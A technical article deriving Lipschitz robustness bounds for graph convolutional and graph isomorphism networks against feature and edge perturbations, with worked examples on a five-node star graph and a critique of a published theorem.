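# Lipschitz bounds for graph convolutional and graph isomorphism networks

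## Graph networks, input changes and the Lipschitz constant

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them, usually with a list of numbers attached to each node. Chemists apply these networks to molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and others apply them to social networks, citation records and fraud detection. Like other neural networks, they can give a different answer after a small, deliberately chosen change to the input. An attacker might alter a few numbers on a few nodes, or delete one edge and add another. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey of the field, calls searches for such changes strikingly effective and notes that fraud detection faces real opponents who adapt.

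A Lipschitz constant sets a limit, provable in advance, on how far a network's output can move when its input changes by a given amount. For the graph convolutional network (GCN) and the graph isomorphism network (GIN), the constant depends on the trained weights, the activation functions, the number of layers and the graph.

### The two networks

A graph with nodes numbered 1 to n has an n × n adjacency matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row per node, containing that node's numerical features. Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced the GCN in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* and tested it on Cora, a citation dataset with 2,708 documents as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. For Cora, each row of X has 1,433 entries, which record the words the document uses.

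The task on Cora is node classification. The network must assign each document to one of seven classes, and training uses the labels of only 20 documents per class. In graph classification, the network labels a whole graph, for example a molecule as toxic or non-toxic. A network for that task ends with a readout, which combines the vectors of all nodes into one, often by adding them up.

Both networks update a matrix H of node vectors layer by layer, starting from H = X. A GCN layer turns H into φ(SHW). The propagation matrix S mixes vectors between nodes, the learned weight matrix W mixes the features within each node, and the activation φ applies a function such as tanh to each entry separately.

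To build S, Kipf and Welling first give every node a self-loop, an edge to itself, which turns A into A + I. They then divide the entry for nodes u and v by √((1+d_u)(1+d_v)), where d is a node's number of neighbours. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) writes the same layer one node at a time. Each node multiplies its own vector and its neighbours' vectors by W, then adds them using the entries of S as weights. Kipf and Welling chose this normalisation because an earlier form of the matrix had eigenvalues as large as 2, and they warned that applying it layer after layer could cause numerical instability and make the training gradients explode or vanish. They were concerned about growth across layers because of its effect on training, not yet because of robustness.

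GIN sums the features of a node's neighbours because an average would be the same for one red and one blue neighbour as for two red and two blue, while the sums differ. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves that a network built on sums, given enough layers and suitable functions, separates every pair of graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test separates. This test is a classical procedure that repeatedly relabels nodes according to their neighbours' labels. The paper also proves that no network that works by aggregating neighbours' features can separate more pairs than the test does.

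A GIN layer turns H into MLP(SH), where S = A + (1+ζ)I. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small ordinary neural network of alternating weight matrices and activations, and it acts on each node's row. The number ζ, fixed by hand or learned, adjusts how much a node's own vector counts relative to its neighbours'. Xu and colleagues call this number ε, but *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) calls it ζ and uses ε for the attacker's budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

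### A star with four leaves

A small graph makes the difference concrete. Take one centre joined to four leaves, with no other edges. The centre has four neighbours and each leaf has one, so the GCN's normalisation gives 1/5 for the centre's self-loop, 1/2 for each leaf's, and 1/√10 ≈ 0.316 for each edge:

| GCN: S | centre | leaf 1 | leaf 2 | leaf 3 | leaf 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| centre | 0.2 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
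| leaf 1 | 0.316 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| leaf 2 | 0.316 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| leaf 3 | 0.316 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| leaf 4 | 0.316 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

GIN leaves the edges at full weight:

| GIN: S | centre | leaf 1 | leaf 2 | leaf 3 | leaf 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| centre | 1+ζ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| leaf 1 | 1 | 1+ζ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| leaf 2 | 1 | 0 | 1+ζ | 0 | 0 |
| leaf 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1+ζ | 0 |
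| leaf 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1+ζ |

If each node has a single feature, 1 on each leaf and 0 on the centre, one multiplication by S gives the centre a value of about 1.26 in the GCN and 4 in the GIN. The GCN is only loosely "averaging", because the centre's five weights add up to about 1.46 and a leaf's to about 0.82, rather than 1. Xu and colleagues describe the GCN as taking a plain mean, which would give the centre 0.8.

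Papers also differ on whether the GCN's matrix includes self-loops. Abbahaddou and colleagues leave them out, as do Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024) in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*. On the star, leaving them out makes every edge weight 0.5 and every diagonal entry 0, so a leaf's new vector depends only on the centre. Two published bounds may therefore use different S, which matters when comparing them.

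The running example has two layers on this star, with weight matrices whose spectral norms (defined below) are 3 and 2. In the simplest case, each node has one feature and the weights are the numbers 3 and 2. For GIN, the example sets ζ = 0 and gives each perceptron one weight matrix and one activation, so the two networks differ only in S. This is a simplification, since Xu and colleagues found that one-layer perceptrons are not enough for GIN's full power to tell graphs apart.

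### What the constant measures

For f(x) = 3x + 1, two inputs 0.1 apart always give outputs 0.3 apart, so the Lipschitz constant is 3. The function f(x) = x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line, because it gets steeper without limit. On the interval from −1 to 1, its Lipschitz constant is 2, the steepest slope it reaches there.

The general definition needs only a distance between inputs and a distance between outputs. A function f has Lipschitz constant C if C is the smallest number for which

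distance(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ C · distance(x, x′)

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. If C is at most 1 the function never pushes two points further apart, and the literature calls it 1-Lipschitz or nonexpansive. For a trained network C is usually unknown, and what papers prove is an upper bound on it.

A network's Lipschitz constant is usually bounded by multiplying the constants of its layers, which gives the product bound. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. The product bound can be larger than the true constant C. Suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so C = 1, but the product bound is 4.

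For matrices the word "distance" hides a choice. Three norms, or measures of size, recur in this literature:

- The Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It treats the matrix as one long vector and suits a change ΔX to all node features together.
- The spectral norm ‖M‖₂ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector's ordinary Euclidean length. It equals the largest singular value of M.
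- The largest-row norm ‖M‖_∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. It is the largest stretching factor if the size of a vector means its biggest entry.

The matrix M with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1) has Frobenius norm √10 ≈ 3.16, spectral norm √8 ≈ 2.83 and largest-row norm (the largest sum of absolute values in a row) 4. Multiplying M by the vector (1, 1) gives (4, 0). The vector's Euclidean length grows from 1.41 to 4, a factor of 2.83, and its largest entry grows from 1 to 4, a factor of 4. Both factors are correct Lipschitz constants of the same function. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) gives the spectral norm as the constant of a linear layer when vectors are measured by Euclidean length, and the largest-row norm when they are measured by their largest entry. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) includes both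 the input norm and the output norm in its symbol for the constant, because the two can differ.

The choice of norm matters at the scale of real data. The feature matrix X for Cora has about 3.9 million entries. Changing every entry by 0.1 gives a change of size 0.1 when measured by the largest entry, but about 197 in the Frobenius norm. A Lipschitz constant of 5 would therefore give very different guarantees under the two measures. Norms can also differ within a single paper. Abbahaddou and colleagues use largest-row norms of the weights in one of their GCN bounds for feature changes, and spectral norms in their bound for edge changes.

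The Frobenius and spectral norms work together in one inequality:

‖S ΔX W‖_F ≤ ‖S‖₂ · ‖ΔX‖_F · ‖W‖₂.

Multiplying ΔX by S stretches each column by a factor of at most ‖S‖₂, and multiplying by W stretches each row by a factor of at most ‖W‖₂. The graph and the weights therefore contribute separate factors to the Lipschitz bound.

### Where the approach came from

Work on controlling the Lipschitz constants of deep networks began with image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy and colleagues, showed that imperceptible changes to an image could make a classifier err, and proposed inspecting each layer's Lipschitz bound to explain this. The eight bounds it lists for AlexNet, an image network, range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000 before any allowance for normalisation layers. The paper correctly noted that a small upper bound rules out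 harmful changes, although a large one does not show that they exist. It suggested penalising large bounds in training but did not develop the idea. Four years later, Cisse and colleagues turned it into an algorithm that keeps weight matrices close to orthogonal, because the constant can otherwise grow exponentially with depth.

The first graph networks, from 2005 and 2009, had to meet this condition for another reason. According to Kipf and Welling, these networks repeated one propagation step until the node vectors converged, which required the step to be a contraction, a map with a Lipschitz constant below 1. Later designs dropped the requirement.

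Recent reviews view Lipschitz bounds favourably, but with reservations. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare four kinds of defence and conclude that only building Lipschitz bounds into the network both strengthens the model and gives a deterministic guarantee. Computing the guarantee takes a single run of the network. Some of these authors build such networks themselves, so their verdict is not neutral. Brau and colleagues concede that multiplying layer constants after ordinary training usually gives a very pessimistic bound. Luo and colleagues describe the research as scattered, and had to correct constants published in earlier papers for two standard activation functions. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* still calls certified guarantees for graphs a limited achievement.

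### Changing features and changing edges

Graphs are difficult partly because the input both supplies the features and helps determine the function applied to them. Suppose an attacker changes only the features, from X to X + ΔX, after training has fixed the weights. S stays the same, so the network computes the same function at a different point. Everything said so far about Lipschitz constants still applies, with S as an extra linear step in each layer.

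If the attacker changes edges, A changes and S changes with it, so the same features pass through a different computation at every layer. Abbahaddou and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to extending results from ordinary networks, whose computation stays fixed when the input changes. A proof about edge changes has to compare two networks, one using S and the other using the altered matrix S′.

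In the star, deleting the edge between the centre and leaf 4 changes only two entries of S in the GIN, both from 1 to 0. In the GCN, the same deletion changes ten of the thirteen non-zero entries, because the weights depend on the node degrees. The two entries for the deleted edge drop to 0, while the centre's self-loop rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the three remaining edges from 0.316 to 0.354, and the self-loop of the now isolated leaf from 0.5 to 1.

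Changes to unweighted edges are also discrete, since each edge is either present or absent. *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* (2026) therefore analyzes edge additions and deletions without assuming that they are small, and keeps features and parameters fixed.

Abbahaddou and colleagues combine both kinds of change in a single distance between a graph and its altered copy, defined as α times the size of the change in A plus β times the size of the change in X. Because the numbering of nodes is arbitrary, they take the smallest value over all renumberings of the altered copy. Setting α = 0 and β = 1 measures feature changes alone, while α = 1 and β = 0 measures edge changes alone. An attacker with a budget of ε can use only altered graphs within distance ε of the original.

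## What 1-Lipschitz activations contribute

The bound on S ΔX W covers two of the three steps in a layer. The third step, the activation φ, acts on each entry of SHW separately. The steeper φ is, the more it can stretch distances.

Suppose the slope of φ never exceeds c in absolute value. Then for any two numbers a and b,

|φ(a) − φ(b)| ≤ c · |a − b|,

because a curve cannot rise or fall by more than its steepest slope times the horizontal distance. Corners do no harm. ReLU, which outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, has a corner at zero, and the inequality still holds there with c = 1. For two matrices M and M′, the inequality holds at every entry. Squaring it, adding over all entries and taking the square root gives

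‖φ(M) − φ(M′)‖_F ≤ c · ‖M − M′‖_F.

A GCN layer therefore multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most c · ‖S‖₂ · ‖W‖₂, and the activations in L layers contribute a factor of c^L to the bound. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, analyse ordinary networks with no activation after the last layer, so the exponent there is L − 1. In a GIN, the exponent is the number of activations rather than layers, since each layer's perceptron may contain several.

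If c = 1, then c^L = 1 at every depth, so the activation contributes no factor to the bound. This is why authors assume c = 1. Ennadir and colleagues require "only 1-Lipschitz continuous activation functions" for both GCN and GIN, and give tanh as a common example. Their bound for feature changes in a two-layer GCN therefore contains the norms of both weight matrices and no term for φ.

### The slopes of common activations

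Many standard activations meet the assumption, but several popular ones do not:

| Activation | φ(x) | Largest slope | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | (e^x − e^−x) / (e^x + e^−x) | 1 | x = 0 |
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 1 | every x > 0 |
| leaky ReLU | max(αx, x), with α between 0 and 1 | 1 | every x > 0 |
| softplus | log(1 + e^x) | 1 | in the limit of large x |
| sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^−x) | 0.25 | x = 0 |
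| ELU with α = 1 | x if x > 0, otherwise e^x − 1 | 1 | every x ≥ 0 |
| SiLU, also called Swish | x · sigmoid(x) | 1.10 | x ≈ 2.40 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x), where Φ is the normal distribution function | 1.13 | x ≈ 1.41 |
| SELU | 1.0507x if x > 0, otherwise 1.7581(e^x − 1) | 1.76 | just below x = 0 |

Luo and colleagues give all of these values except SELU's. They prove the less obvious ones and check them with a numerical search for the steepest point. SELU's value follows from differentiating its formula. The slope at a negative x is 1.7581e^x, which approaches 1.7581 as x rises to zero.

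Scaman and Virmaux put the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant at 1, which Luo and colleagues correct to 1/4. Bounds that use the older value are still valid, because a function with constant 1/4 is also 1-Lipschitz, but they are larger than necessary, by a factor of 16 over two layers and about a million over ten.

GELU and SiLU have Lipschitz constants above 1 because they approach the line y = x from below as x grows. Both equal 0 at x = 0, then fall below the line (at x = 1, GELU is 0.84 and SiLU is 0.73), and later close the gap. The gap can shrink only where the slope of the curve exceeds 1. Softplus approaches the same line from above, which does not require a slope greater than 1.

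GELU raises the bound modestly in shallow networks and more in deep ones. Two layers multiply the bound by 1.1289² ≈ 1.27, and ten layers by 1.1289¹⁰ ≈ 3.36. In the running example, the weights contribute 3 × 2 = 6 to the product bound, and GELU raises this to about 7.65. Ennadir and colleagues' bound squares the product of the norms, so two GELU layers would multiply it by about 1.62. SELU raises the product bound far more than GELU does, by a factor of about 3.1 over two layers and 280 over ten.

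These factors are of little use without the weights. Dividing GELU by 1.129 makes it 1-Lipschitz, but the next weight matrix must then be 1.129 times larger for the network to compute the same function, so the bound does not change. Similarly, since tanh(x) = 2 · sigmoid(2x) − 1, a sigmoid can reproduce tanh up to a constant if the weights before and after it both double. The doubling multiplies the bound by 4, which cancels the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant of 1/4.

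### Four properties of an activation

Besides being 1-Lipschitz, tanh maps 0 to 0, stays between −1 and 1, and is smooth. Proofs also use these three properties, but a paper that needs one of them may mention only that φ is 1-Lipschitz. Verma and Zhang (2019), in *Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, define smoothness as a limit on how quickly the slope changes: |φ′(x) − φ′(y)| ≤ ν · |x − y| for some fixed ν. For tanh, ν is about 0.77.

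| Activation | Slope at most 1 | φ(0) = 0 | Bounded output | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | yes | yes | no | no |
| ELU with α = 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| softplus | yes | no (0.69) | no | yes |
| sigmoid | yes | no (0.5) | yes | yes |
| SiLU, GELU | no | yes | no | yes |
| SELU | no | yes | no | no |

A bound on the effect of feature changes depends only on the slope of φ. The original and altered features pass through the same φ, so any constant it adds to both outputs, such as softplus's value of 0.69 at zero, cancels in the difference. The value of φ at zero and its output range are useful for edge changes, where a proof must also bound the size of the node vectors.

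Smoothness matters for results about training. Verma and Zhang study how much the loss of a trained single-layer graph convolutional network changes when one of its m training examples is replaced. They compare two training runs that start from the same weights and use the same examples in the same order, except for one. The weights of the two runs start to differ once that example is used, and the proof has to bound the difference.

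Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient contains the slope φ′. When both runs process the same example, they compute φ′ at slightly different weights. Because φ is smooth, the two slopes are also close, so the expected gap between the weights grows by at most a fixed factor per step. When the runs process the example that differs, which happens with probability 1/m at each step, a bound on the slope is enough to ensure that the step adds at most a fixed amount to the gap.

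The argument for shared examples fails for ReLU. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so if the feature is 1 and the two runs have weights of −0.001 and 0.001, one slope is 0 and the other is 1. The weights differ by only 0.002, but the gradients can differ by the full size of the nonzero one. Verma and Zhang acknowledge that their analysis excludes ReLU, which Kipf and Welling used in the hidden layer of the original GCN. This exclusion limits the proof but does not show that ReLU networks are less stable. The result concerns changes to the training data, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who alters the input of a trained network.

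### Tanh away from zero

Tanh has a slope of 1 only at zero. The slope falls to about 0.42 at an input of 1, 0.07 at 2 and 0.01 at 3 as the output flattens near 1. This flattening, called saturation, doesn't affect a global Lipschitz constant, which must hold at the steepest point.

Scaman and Virmaux show the loss with an exact formula. For a given input, they multiply the weight matrices in order, placing between each pair a diagonal matrix of the slopes of φ at the values that reach it. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this product over all inputs. The product bound replaces every slope with 1, whatever the input.

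For a single isolated node with one feature x, the GCN propagation matrix is the number 1, so with the running example's weights the network computes tanh(2 tanh(3x)). The product bound is 6, and the network's slope equals it at x = 0, where both tanh slopes are 1. At x = 1/3, the first tanh has input 1 and slope 0.420, and the second has input 1.52 and slope 0.173. The network's slope there is 3 × 0.420 × 2 × 0.173 ≈ 0.44, about one fourteenth of the global constant.

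The slope of 0.44 does not give a guarantee around x = 1/3. If the attacker may change x by up to 1/3, then with a slope of 0.44 the output would change by at most 0.15. But moving x to 0 changes the output from 0.91 to 0, because the input moves from the flat part of tanh into the steep part.

A valid local bound must use the largest slope anywhere in the permitted range. Luo and colleagues therefore define the local Lipschitz constant as a supremum over the whole region. If the attacker may change x by only 0.1, the first tanh receives values between 0.7 and 1.3, where its slope is at most 0.63. The second receives values between 1.21 and 1.72, where its slope is at most 0.30. The local constant is about 1.14, which is higher than the slope at the centre but still far below 6. If the attacker may change x by up to 1/3, the range includes zero and the local constant is 6 again.

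On a larger graph, the value that enters φ at a node also depends on the features of its neighbours, so an attacker can move the node's tanh out of saturation by changing only a neighbour's features. A local bound must therefore track the range of possible values through every layer, including changes that arrive along edges.

### The cost in expressive power

A 1-Lipschitz activation can still be a poor choice for a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. Some training methods keep the spectral norm of every weight matrix at or below 1, which makes the entire network 1-Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues describe a 2019 finding by Anil, Lucas and Grosse that, in such networks, a plain stack of layers with ReLU cannot represent the absolute value |x| while preserving the norm of the gradient.

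The function |x| is 1-Lipschitz, with slope −1 for x < 0 and 1 for x > 0. A network of 1-Lipschitz layers can match these slopes only if every layer preserves the norm of the gradient, because no later layer can increase it. ReLU zeroes the part of the gradient that passes through any inactive unit.

A small network shows the loss. Let the hidden layer compute x/√2 and −x/√2, so its weight vector has length 1, and apply ReLU. The result is (x/√2, 0) for positive x and (0, −x/√2) for negative x. The output weight vector (1/√2, 1/√2), also of length 1, then gives |x|/2. Without bias terms, no other weight vectors of length 1 can make both sides steeper, even with more hidden units, because the steepness on the left and the steepness on the right add up to at most 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

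Tanh has a related problem. Its slope is 1 only at zero, so it shrinks the gradient at every other input. Five successive tanh layers with weights of 1 have a combined slope of 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.10 at x = 1. Ordinary training can compensate with larger weights, but a limit on the weight norms prevents this.

To remedy this, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's values into groups of fixed size and sorts each group in descending order. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of both the vector and the gradient. GroupSort is also 1-Lipschitz, because sorting two lists never increases the Euclidean distance between them. Each output depends on the whole group, so GroupSort is not an elementwise activation.

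In the small network above, GroupSort with groups of two turns (x/√2, −x/√2) into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). Output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 then give |x|. Both weight vectors still have length 1, but the network now has slope −1 for x < 0 and slope 1 for x > 0.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved a universal approximation theorem for GroupSort networks with suitable limits on their weights. They showed that a family of Lipschitz functions can approximate every function with the same Lipschitz bound if the family is closed under maximum and minimum and can fit any two permitted values at any two points. GroupSort networks meet the first condition because sorting a pair produces its maximum and minimum. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof relies on measuring inputs by their largest entry and does not immediately extend to Euclidean distance.

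A different arrangement of layers avoids the problem while keeping ReLU. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed region. A residual layer adds its input to the output of its nonlinear part. One published design includes the special case x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|, so a single layer followed by a change of sign gives the absolute value. Both approximation theorems apply to networks with a single number as output. Brau and colleagues know of no corresponding result for networks with several outputs, such as a classifier with one score per class.

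## How a GCN responds to changes in node features

Suppose an attacker changes the features from X to X + ΔX and leaves the edges alone. Let H and H′ be the node vectors that enter a GCN layer in the original and the altered run. If φ is 1-Lipschitz, three steps bound the difference between the layer's two outputs:

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| ‖φ(SHW) − φ(SH′W)‖_F ≤ ‖SHW − SH′W‖_F | φ never increases distances |
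| ‖SHW − SH′W‖_F = ‖S(H − H′)W‖_F | both runs use the same S and W |
| ‖S(H − H′)W‖_F ≤ ‖S‖₂ · ‖W‖₂ · ‖H − H′‖_F | the norm inequality for S ΔX W |

The middle step fails for edge changes, which alter S.

The difference that leaves one layer is the difference that enters the next, so the factors multiply. For L layers with weights W₁ to W_L,

‖change in output‖_F ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂ · ‖S‖₂^L · ‖ΔX‖_F.

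Bias terms cancel when the two runs are subtracted, and a last layer without an activation leaves the bound as it is.

*On the Importance of Sampling in Training GCNs* (2021) contains the same one-layer argument, but with the Frobenius norms of S and W in place of the spectral norms. The resulting bound is valid but much larger. On a ring of 2,708 nodes, the size of Cora, S has 8,124 entries of 1/3 and a Frobenius norm of about 30, so over two layers it contributes a factor of about 900, compared with 1 under the spectral norm.

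### Why the graph drops out

The GCN's S has spectral norm 1 on every graph. S is symmetric, so its spectral norm is the largest value of |xᵀSx| over vectors x of length 1. For any x, with one number x_v per node,

‖x‖² − xᵀSx = the sum over all edges of (x_u/√(1+d_u) − x_v/√(1+d_v))².

To check this, expand the squares. Node u appears in d_u of them, which gives x_u² · d_u/(1+d_u), or x_u² minus its self-loop term. The cross terms are the edge entries of S. A similar expansion with plus signs gives

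‖x‖² + xᵀSx = the sum over all edges of (x_u/√(1+d_u) + x_v/√(1+d_v))², plus the sum over all nodes of 2x_v²/(1+d_v).

Neither right-hand side can be negative, so |xᵀSx| ≤ ‖x‖² and the spectral norm is at most 1. It equals 1 because setting x_v = √(1+d_v) makes every term in the first sum zero. Oono and Suzuki (2019) prove in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* that the eigenvalue 1 occurs once for each connected component and that all other eigenvalues lie strictly between −1 and 1. Without self-loops, −1 can also be an eigenvalue, as it is for the star, but the spectral norm is still 1.

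The bound for the whole graph therefore reduces to

‖change in output‖_F ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂ · ‖ΔX‖_F,

whether the graph is a molecule or a social network. This depends on the normalisation. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints* (2021) gives the rule for layers that apply a function of S, called a graph filter: the filter's Lipschitz constant is its largest absolute value over the eigenvalues of S. A GCN layer applies S itself, so the constant is 1. With the matrix that Kipf and Welling rejected, whose largest eigenvalue is 2, ten layers would contribute a factor of 1,024.

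On the star with weights 3 and 2, the bound is 6, which is also the true Lipschitz constant with tanh and one feature per node. If X changes from 0 to a tiny multiple of (√5, √2, √2, √2, √2), with the centre first, the output moves six times as far as the input, because multiplying by S leaves this vector unchanged and tanh has slope 1 at zero. With wider weight matrices, the true constant can fall below the product bound.

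Graph classification adds a readout that sums or averages the node vectors. Summing n vectors can increase the change by a factor of √n, which raises the bound for the star from 6 to about 13.4. Averaging them instead divides the original bound by √n, which gives about 2.7 for the star.

### From one node to another

The Frobenius bound limits the total movement of all node vectors but not the movement of any particular node. For that, let r_u be the length of the change in node u's vector. The entries of S are never negative, so for one layer the triangle inequality gives

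new r_u ≤ ‖W‖₂ · (the sum over all nodes w of S_uw · r_w).

Each layer multiplies the list of changes by S and by one weight norm. If the attacker changes only node v, by a vector δ, then after L layers

‖change at u‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂ · (S^L)_uv · ‖δ‖.

The entry (S^L)_uv is the sum of the weights of all walks from u to v that take L steps, each along an edge or a self-loop. A walk's weight is the product of the entries of S along the way. This product contains 1/(1+d) for every node the walk passes through and 1/√(1+d) for each of its two ends, so walks through high-degree nodes contribute little to the sum. If v is more than L edges from u, no such walk exists, and a change in v's features does not affect the output at u.

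On the star, two two-step walks join a leaf to the centre. One stays at the leaf and then crosses the edge, with weight 0.5 × 0.316 ≈ 0.158. The other crosses first and then stays at the centre, with weight 0.316 × 0.2 ≈ 0.063. Together they give 0.221. The full set of two-step entries is:

| Node changed | Node observed | Entry of S² | Bound with weights 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaf | same leaf | 0.35 | 2.10 |
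| leaf | centre | 0.221 | 1.33 |
| leaf | another leaf | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| centre | centre | 0.44 | 2.64 |
| centre | any leaf | 0.221 | 1.33 |

An attacker who controls one leaf can therefore change the five outputs, taken together, by at most √(2.10² + 1.33² + 3 × 0.60²) ≈ 2.69 times the size of the change to that leaf's features. The whole-graph bound of 6 is more than twice as large because it also covers attackers who change every node at once.

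*On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks* (Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound with the same power of S for a wider class of networks. It extends a result by Topping and colleagues (2022) for nodes with one feature. The bound uses a coarser measure of the weights than the spectral norm, namely the largest entry times the width of the layer. For a 16 × 16 identity matrix, this measure is 16 and the spectral norm is 1.

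A GCN can also respond too little to changes in node features. When (S^L)_uv is very small, node u can barely use information from v, a problem known as over-squashing. On a long ring, every non-zero entry of S is 1/3 and only one five-step walk joins two nodes five edges apart, so their entry in S⁵ is (1/3)⁵ = 1/243. For a change in one node's features to change the other's output by an equal amount, the product of the weight norms must be at least 243, as when each of the five layers has a weight norm of 3. The whole-graph bound is then also at least 243.

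Di Giovanni and colleagues tested the effect of width by training GCNs to carry a label from one node to another on three kinds of graph, with as many layers as the distance between the nodes. Wider networks succeeded over longer distances. They caution that increasing the width or the weights makes the network more sensitive everywhere, not only between the two nodes that need to communicate.

### Row sums and spectral norms

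If the attacker can change every node's features by up to ε, the contributions from all nodes add up. The change at node u is at most the product of ε, the weight norms, and the sum of row u of S^L.

For one layer on the star, the centre's row sums to about 1.46, although the spectral norm of S is 1. Five entries of 1/5 would sum to 1, but the four edge entries are each 1/√(5 × 2), which is larger than 1/5 because a leaf has fewer neighbours than the centre. The sum grows with the difference in degree, and a centre with 100 leaves has a row sum of about 7.0. On a regular graph, where all nodes have the same number of neighbours, every row sums to 1 and the largest-row norm equals the spectral norm, while on any other connected graph the largest-row norm is greater.

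For two layers on the star, the centre's row of S² sums to about 1.33, so the row bound is 6 × 1.33 ≈ 7.95. The spectral bound is 6, but it multiplies the Frobenius norm of the whole change, while the row bound multiplies the largest change at any one node. If all five nodes change by ε, the Frobenius norm is √5 · ε, so the spectral bound limits the centre's movement to 13.4ε. The row bound limits it to 7.95ε and is the better guarantee against this attacker. If ε instead limits the Frobenius norm of the whole change, the spectral bound of 6ε is smaller.

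The order of operations also matters. For the star's centre, the row sum of S^L settles at about 1.36 as the number of layers L grows. Raising the largest row sum of S to the power L instead gives 1.46 for one layer but about 45 for ten.

### The published theorem

Abbahaddou and colleagues published the row-sum bound as part of their Theorem 4.1. For a GCN with L layers, 1-Lipschitz activations and a feature budget of ε, their proof arrives at two inequalities:

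- The largest change at any node is at most ε · ‖W₁‖_∞ · … · ‖W_L‖_∞ · max ŵ_u.
- The changes at all nodes add up to at most ε · ‖W₁‖₁ · … · ‖W_L‖₁ · Σ ŵ_u, where ‖W‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column.

The theorem then converts these limits into a probability statement. That statement depends on the graph through ŵ_u, defined as the sum of normalised walks "of length (L-1)" from node u.

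The derivation above gives the same form, with ŵ_u equal to the sum of row u of S^L. But that sum runs over walks with L edges, not L − 1. The formula in the paper's proof agrees, since it has one nested sum per layer. The paper's wording cannot be right if length means the number of edges. With a single layer, the walks would then have no edges, and every ŵ_u would be 1. Yet on the star, with a weight of 1 and all features near zero, raising every feature by a tiny ε moves the centre by 1.46ε. The stated length may instead count the nodes between the two ends, of which there are L − 1. Abbahaddou's thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, repeats "length (L-1)" in both the theorem and its proof.

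Three other details matter to anyone who computes the bound:

- The proof, unlike the main text, includes self-loops in S. On the star with two layers, max ŵ_u is 1 without self-loops and 1.33 with them.
- The proof multiplies node vectors by W from the left. In the form φ(SHW), W acts from the right, so the largest row sum and the largest column sum of W change places. If W simply adds two features together, raising both by ε moves the output by 2ε. The largest column sum of W is 2, as required, but its largest row sum is only 1.
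- The printed formula attaches the change at node u to every walk, where it should use the change at the walk's far end. The final bound survives because both changes are at most ε.

Abbahaddou and colleagues interpret ŵ_u as a measure of density. They argue that sparser graphs tend to have smaller sums of normalised walks and so are more robust, but the normalisation largely removes this effect. Every ŵ_u is 1 at any depth both on a ring, where each node has two neighbours, and on a complete graph, where every node is joined to every other. A five-node star has fewer edges than a ring or complete graph of the same size, but its largest ŵ_u for two layers is 1.33. Unequal degrees raise the largest ŵ_u above 1. The sum of ŵ_u over all nodes doesn't track density either. It is about 4.81 on the star and 5 on both the ring and the complete graph.

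### What depth does

Each layer multiplies the bound by its weight norm. With ten layers, the bound is about 58 if every norm is 1.5 and about 0.11 if every norm is 0.8. This is why Abbahaddou and colleagues control the weight norms in GCORN, their more robust version of the GCN.

The product bound reflects the worst direction of change, but repeated averaging damps most other directions. If one leaf's feature on the star rises by a small amount and another's falls by the same amount, the changes cancel at the centre and each leaf keeps half of its own change, so S multiplies this perturbation by 0.5. With weights 3 and 2, the perturbation grows by a factor of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 near X = 0, rather than 6. In a ten-layer network with weights of 1.5, it shrinks to about 6% of its original size, while the product bound allows growth by a factor of 58.

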